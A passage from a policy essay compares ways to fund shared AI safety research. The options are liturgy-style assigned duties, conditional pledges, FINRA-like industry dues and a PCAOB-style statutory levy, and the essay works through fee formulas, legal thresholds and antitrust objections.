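| AI liturgy | A public body sets the job and a minimum standard | The firm it appoints | A fine, or a bill for having someone else do the job | The firm, within the assignment |
| Conditional pledge | The firms, in advance | Signatories, once enough have joined | Nothing, unless it signed and then defaulted | Whoever the agreement names |
| Industry dues | The industry body's board | Members | Expulsion, which hurts only if firms need to belong | The board |
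| Statutory levy | A legislature or regulator, by formula | Every firm above a threshold | Legal penalties | A public body |

### A year of testing as a liturgy

Under an AI liturgy, a public body would assign specific jobs to specific firms. It might tell one developer to fund a year of independent tests of whether leading models can help someone build a biological weapon, and tell another to maintain a free evaluation tool. It would publish minimum requirements, such as the number of models to test and the deadline, and a firm that did more could claim credit for it. The public body would have to choose the testers, because otherwise the firm would be hiring its own testers.

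Brundage (2026) points out that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Money alone doesn't fix that, because testers also need chips, engineers' time and access to models, which an appointed firm could supply directly. The public body could also assign dull but useful work, such as repairing old tools, that a firm seeking admiration would avoid.

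But the firm would gain by doing the job cheaply, as trierarchs did when they hired the lowest bidder. A liturgy therefore suits work that an inspector can check, such as testing twenty models by June. It is a poor fit for alignment research, because nobody can say in advance what the minimum acceptable work would be.

Taking turns would also be unfair when firms grow this fast. A $50 million job would have cost Anthropic 3.6 per cent of its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, but only 0.3 per cent a year later. The public body would have to reset the size of the job every year or appoint several firms at once.

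### Whether one company could challenge another

An appointed firm might complain that a rival could better afford the job. In Athens the rival could then have offered to swap estates, and that threat discouraged false complaints. Companies cannot make such a swap, because their shareholders and lenders would have to agree, their staff could leave, and competition authorities would want a say.

Their finances are also only partly public. Listed companies publish audited accounts, but a group such as Google does not run its AI research as a separate business with its own income. A private company can choose which figures to publish.

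A modified challenge could keep the inspection without the swap. The appointed firm would name a rival, which would either take the job or go to an arbitrator. In arbitration, both firms would open their accounts and computing records, and the arbitrator would give the job to the one with more resources. A challenger that lost would also pay a penalty.

If the job costs C, the penalty is F and the challenger's chance of winning is p, a challenge is worth making when pC is more than (1 − p)F, or when p is greater than F/(C + F). With a $50 million job and a $50 million penalty, a firm should challenge only if it thinks it has a better than even chance of winning. With a $10 million penalty, it needs only a better than one-in-six chance.

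A developer that had to fund testing could also offer to swap duties with a rival that had to maintain tools. If the rival refused, that would suggest it had the lighter load, although it might refuse because it had the right engineers for maintenance.

But AI regulators probably don't need exchange challenges to find payers. Athenian officials had to choose among some 1,200 rich men whose property they could not inspect. A regulator with ten firms on its list could audit them all every year. Challenges would mainly help uncover resources that auditors find hard to see, such as idle chips. Rivals may hear about these because they recruit each other's staff.

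### Pledges that wait for others

A firm may be willing to pay its share but unwilling to go first. It could promise money on condition that enough of its rivals do the same.

The five-firm model shows why the condition helps. Without prestige, each firm gives $20 million, although the group would do best if each gave $100 million. Suppose all five are asked to pledge $100 million each, and the pledges lapse unless everyone signs. If one firm refuses, every firm goes back to giving $20 million, and the firm that refused is about $81 million worse off than if it had signed. Each firm therefore signs without the threat of a fine.

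But any one firm can block the agreement by refusing to sign. A pledge that needs only four signatures can survive one refusal, but the fifth firm then does best by staying out. It saves $100 million and loses research worth only $22 million to it, so every firm would like to be the one that stays out. In this model, a pledge is worth signing only if at least three firms take part.

The threat to cancel must also be believable. If a firm expects the others to go ahead without it, it has no reason to sign. Signatories should pay into a joint account at the start, because a public promise can be worth little, as Dicaeogenes showed.

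Existing pledges are much looser than this. In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, an initiative of French president Emmanuel Macron, and promised to have shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the document lacks a means of enforcement. Making the promise conditional on other signatures would not provide one. Conditional pledges suit money better than most safety practices, because it is easier to check that $100 million has arrived in an account than that a shutdown mechanism would work in an emergency.

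### Dues and the planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that they meant to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry".

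The companies first wanted a federal body. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised the president against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta, one of the richest potential payers, may therefore refuse to join.

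李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, writes that the planned authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The organisers had not decided whether it would run tests itself or who could be a member. They did not expect to assess Meta or most developers of open models at first.

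Membership was still undecided in September, so presumably how the authority would charge its members was too. FINRA's system is the obvious one to copy. FINRA gets no taxpayer money and relies mostly on three fees, which depend on a brokerage's revenue, its trading and its registered staff (Federal Register, 2024).

The revenue fee works like income tax, with a different rate for each band. FINRA's *Section 1 — Member Regulatory Fees* gives the rates from January 2024, though FINRA has since begun to raise some fees. A brokerage pays $1,200 on its first $1 million of revenue, 0.1732 per cent on the next $24 million and 0.3705 per cent on the $25 million after that. The rate then drops sharply before climbing to 0.1219 per cent on revenue above $25 billion.

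| Annual revenue | Revenue fee | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $16,788 | 0.17 per cent |
| $50 million | $135,393 | 0.27 per cent |
| $5 billion | $2.7 million | 0.05 per cent |
| $68 billion | $66 million | 0.10 per cent |

The last row uses four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. At stockbrokers' rates, the company would owe more than six times the AI Safety Fund's stated total in one year. A brokerage also pays FINRA about $200 a year for each registered employee and a tiny fee on each share sold, up to $8.30 a trade. If its revenue falls, a firm with revenue above $25 million still pays at least the average of three years' revenue fees, so FINRA's income doesn't collapse in a bad year.

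These regulatory fees brought in $990.9 million in 2025, after $150 million in rebates, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). FINRA's board sets its budget, but FINRA must file any new fee with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes the proposal for comment.

FINRA can charge this much because US law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong to it. Expulsion can end a brokerage's business, and FINRA expelled one firm and suspended four in 2025. By contrast, a developer that left the planned authority could keep selling its models. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) names mandatory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency as the key features of this kind of regulator. The planned authority would have industry funding only as long as its members chose to provide it.

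### A levy set by formula

Congress went further when it set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and the listed companies pay for most of its work.

Each year the board draws up a budget and a total fee, and the SEC must approve both. The total cannot exceed the expenses that the law allows the board to recover. The board divides the total between listed companies and brokers. Companies worth less than $75 million are exempt, and the rest split the companies' part in proportion to their average monthly market value over the previous year.

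For 2026 the fee is $306 million, of which companies owe $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. If the companies that pay were worth $70 trillion in total, one worth $1 trillion would owe a seventieth of the $280.3 million, or about $4 million. Nobody has to judge how generous the company should be or how much it benefits from honest auditing.

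A company that thinks the board has miscalculated its share can ask for a correction. If it refuses to pay, its auditor is not allowed to sign a clean opinion on its accounts, and a listed company can hardly do without one. An AI law could copy this by forbidding accredited testers to certify a developer's models while its levy is overdue.

The levy also separates those who pay from the audit firms the board inspects, so a firm can't punish the board by withholding money. But politicians can still cut the total. The 2026 fee is nearly a fifth lower than the year before, following pressure from the SEC. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) quotes the SEC's chairman as saying that the fee works as a tax on public companies. He is right, and like other taxes, the fee needs political support every year.

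### AI law already has lists

Legislators have already begun to draw up the equivalent of wealth rolls for AI developers. California's SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it puts heavier duties on those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission must publish a list of such models, and a developer can argue that its model should not be on it.

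The thresholds in these laws determine who must publish safety plans or report serious incidents. None of the three laws charges developers for shared safety research. They include fines, but fines are a poor basis for a budget because they raise the least when developers comply. California's law also provides for a planned public computing cluster that outside researchers could use, but leaves its funding to the state budget and private donations.

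New York comes closest to a levy. It has put its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises. If developers paid for the AI office in the same way, their money would fund supervision, and research and free tools would still need other funders.

Congress may replace the state lists with one of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write the California and New York laws, and a similar Illinois law, into federal law and then override the states. A single federal list would be a convenient starting point for a levy.

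A fixed threshold can go out of date, as one might have in Athens when fortunes shrank. Better training methods could let a dangerous model fall below a limit on calculations. Thomas would start with a limit of 10²⁶ calculations and let the supervising agency change it, rather than leave it to existing firms, which would set it to suit themselves. He would also let the agency name particular firms that had plainly arranged their affairs to avoid the rules, a power close to the one the archon had.

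### Splitting $500 million

A computing threshold can be used to choose which firms pay, but it is a poor basis for setting how much each one pays, since a start-up and a giant may train models of similar size. The table compares four ways of dividing an annual budget of $500 million among five invented firms. Revenue and market value are in billions of dollars, and the four bills are in millions.

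| Firm | Revenue | Market value | Equal shares | By revenue | By revenue above $5 billion | By market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 900 | 100 | 250 | 275 | 180 |
| B | 40 | 1,000 | 100 | 167 | 175 | 200 |
| C | 15 | 400 | 100 | 62 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 4 | 150 | 100 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| E | 1 | 50 | 100 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Equal shares would take 10 per cent of E's revenue and about 0.17 per cent of A's. A levy proportional to revenue would take 0.42 per cent from every firm. If each firm's first $5 billion is exempt, the rate on the rest rises to 0.5 per cent, D and E pay nothing, and A pays only $25 million more. This looks like the best of the four options, because the small firms contribute so little under the plain revenue rule that exempting them adds little to the larger firms' bills.

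Market value works well for listed companies, whose shares are priced daily, but a private company's last valuation may be months old. Under a market-value rule, E would also pay 1 per cent of its revenue, more than twice what it would pay under the revenue rule, because investors expect it to grow.

A levy based on revenue would need a rule for which revenue counts. Google's total includes advertising, and Microsoft's includes office software. If the levy covered only income from AI, both companies would have a reason to record AI sales under other categories, much as Phaenippus declared debts when it helped his case. Thomas avoids this problem by charging the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to developers. If the five firms bought $200 billion of computing a year, a charge of 0.25 per cent would raise the whole $500 million.

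FINRA's revenue rates would raise only about $100 million from these firms, so an AI body would have to charge roughly five times the rate stockbrokers pay. That would still be less than half a per cent of the firms' revenue.

The difference between dues and a levy becomes clear when a firm leaves. Suppose the firms pay dues to a voluntary body in proportion to their revenue, and B quits. To keep the budget at $500 million, A's bill must rise from $250 million to $375 million. If the remaining firms refuse to make up the gap, the budget falls to $333 million. Either way, A has a new reason to consider quitting too.

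### Objections and how well they hold up

Firm A supplies half of that budget under the plain revenue rule, so a voluntary body would be reluctant to fail one of its models. Under a statutory levy, a firm can't threaten to withhold money, but it still has the influence that comes from knowing more than the regulator. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors to 10 from industry. He would also set minimum and maximum levy rates in law, so that neither the industry nor a hostile administration could underfund the body.

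Competitors worry about who writes the standards. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) notes that Hassabis wanted independent experts and people from the open-source community on the board, which would help address this worry. Exempting a firm's early revenue from the levy would reduce its fee but not the cost of its tests. If every model had to pass a $20 million examination, the cost would be minor for A but would take 2 per cent of E's revenue. The levy could pay for small firms' tests, which may matter more to a start-up than a lower fee.

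Antitrust law is a more immediate problem for the voluntary designs. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this harmed paying subscribers. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a joint slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's response in its title, and Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse.

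Sharing the cost of testing is easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing to slow down, because it does not stop anyone from selling a better product. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells firms how it views a plan before they carry it out. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

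Conditional pledges are therefore safest when they concern money. A pledge to delay a model if four rivals do the same is very close to what the lawsuit alleges. Liturgies and levies largely avoid the problem, because the law imposes them and the firms make no agreement with one another.

A developer might also move abroad. A charge of 0.42 per cent of revenue would be an odd reason to leave, but a levy that came with strict testing might tempt some firms to do so. The solution is to charge for access to the market, wherever a company has its headquarters. Thomas's charge on computing would cover foreign models that run on American machines. It would miss models that serve Americans from overseas, so he would also bar cloud companies and other businesses from offering uncertified foreign models. He accepts that a determined individual could still get round this.

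Finally, compulsory payments may replace voluntary ones. In the standard theory of giving, donors who pay a fixed tax cut their gifts by the same amount, but they can't cut more than they give, and developers give little cash. The gifts traced earlier average about $7 million a year. Adding the highest figure reported for Google DeepMind raises that to $22 million, so at least $478 million of the $500 million levy would be new money. Even if the OpenAI Foundation also cancelled its $130 million of resilience grants, most of the levy would still be new money.

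Gifts in kind are a bigger worry, because a developer that has paid its levy may feel less need to lend engineers or give testers access, and that help is harder to buy with the proceeds. One remedy is to use a levy to fund salaries and research grants, and appointed duties to secure access and computing power. Lawmakers could also let firms deduct the value of some work in kind from their levy, but the firms would then have a reason to overvalue it.

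Compulsion need not end competition for credit either. When Lysias's client boasted of exceeding his legal obligations, the jurors had no easy way to check. If a regulator published what each developer owed beside what it gave, anyone could see how much was extra.
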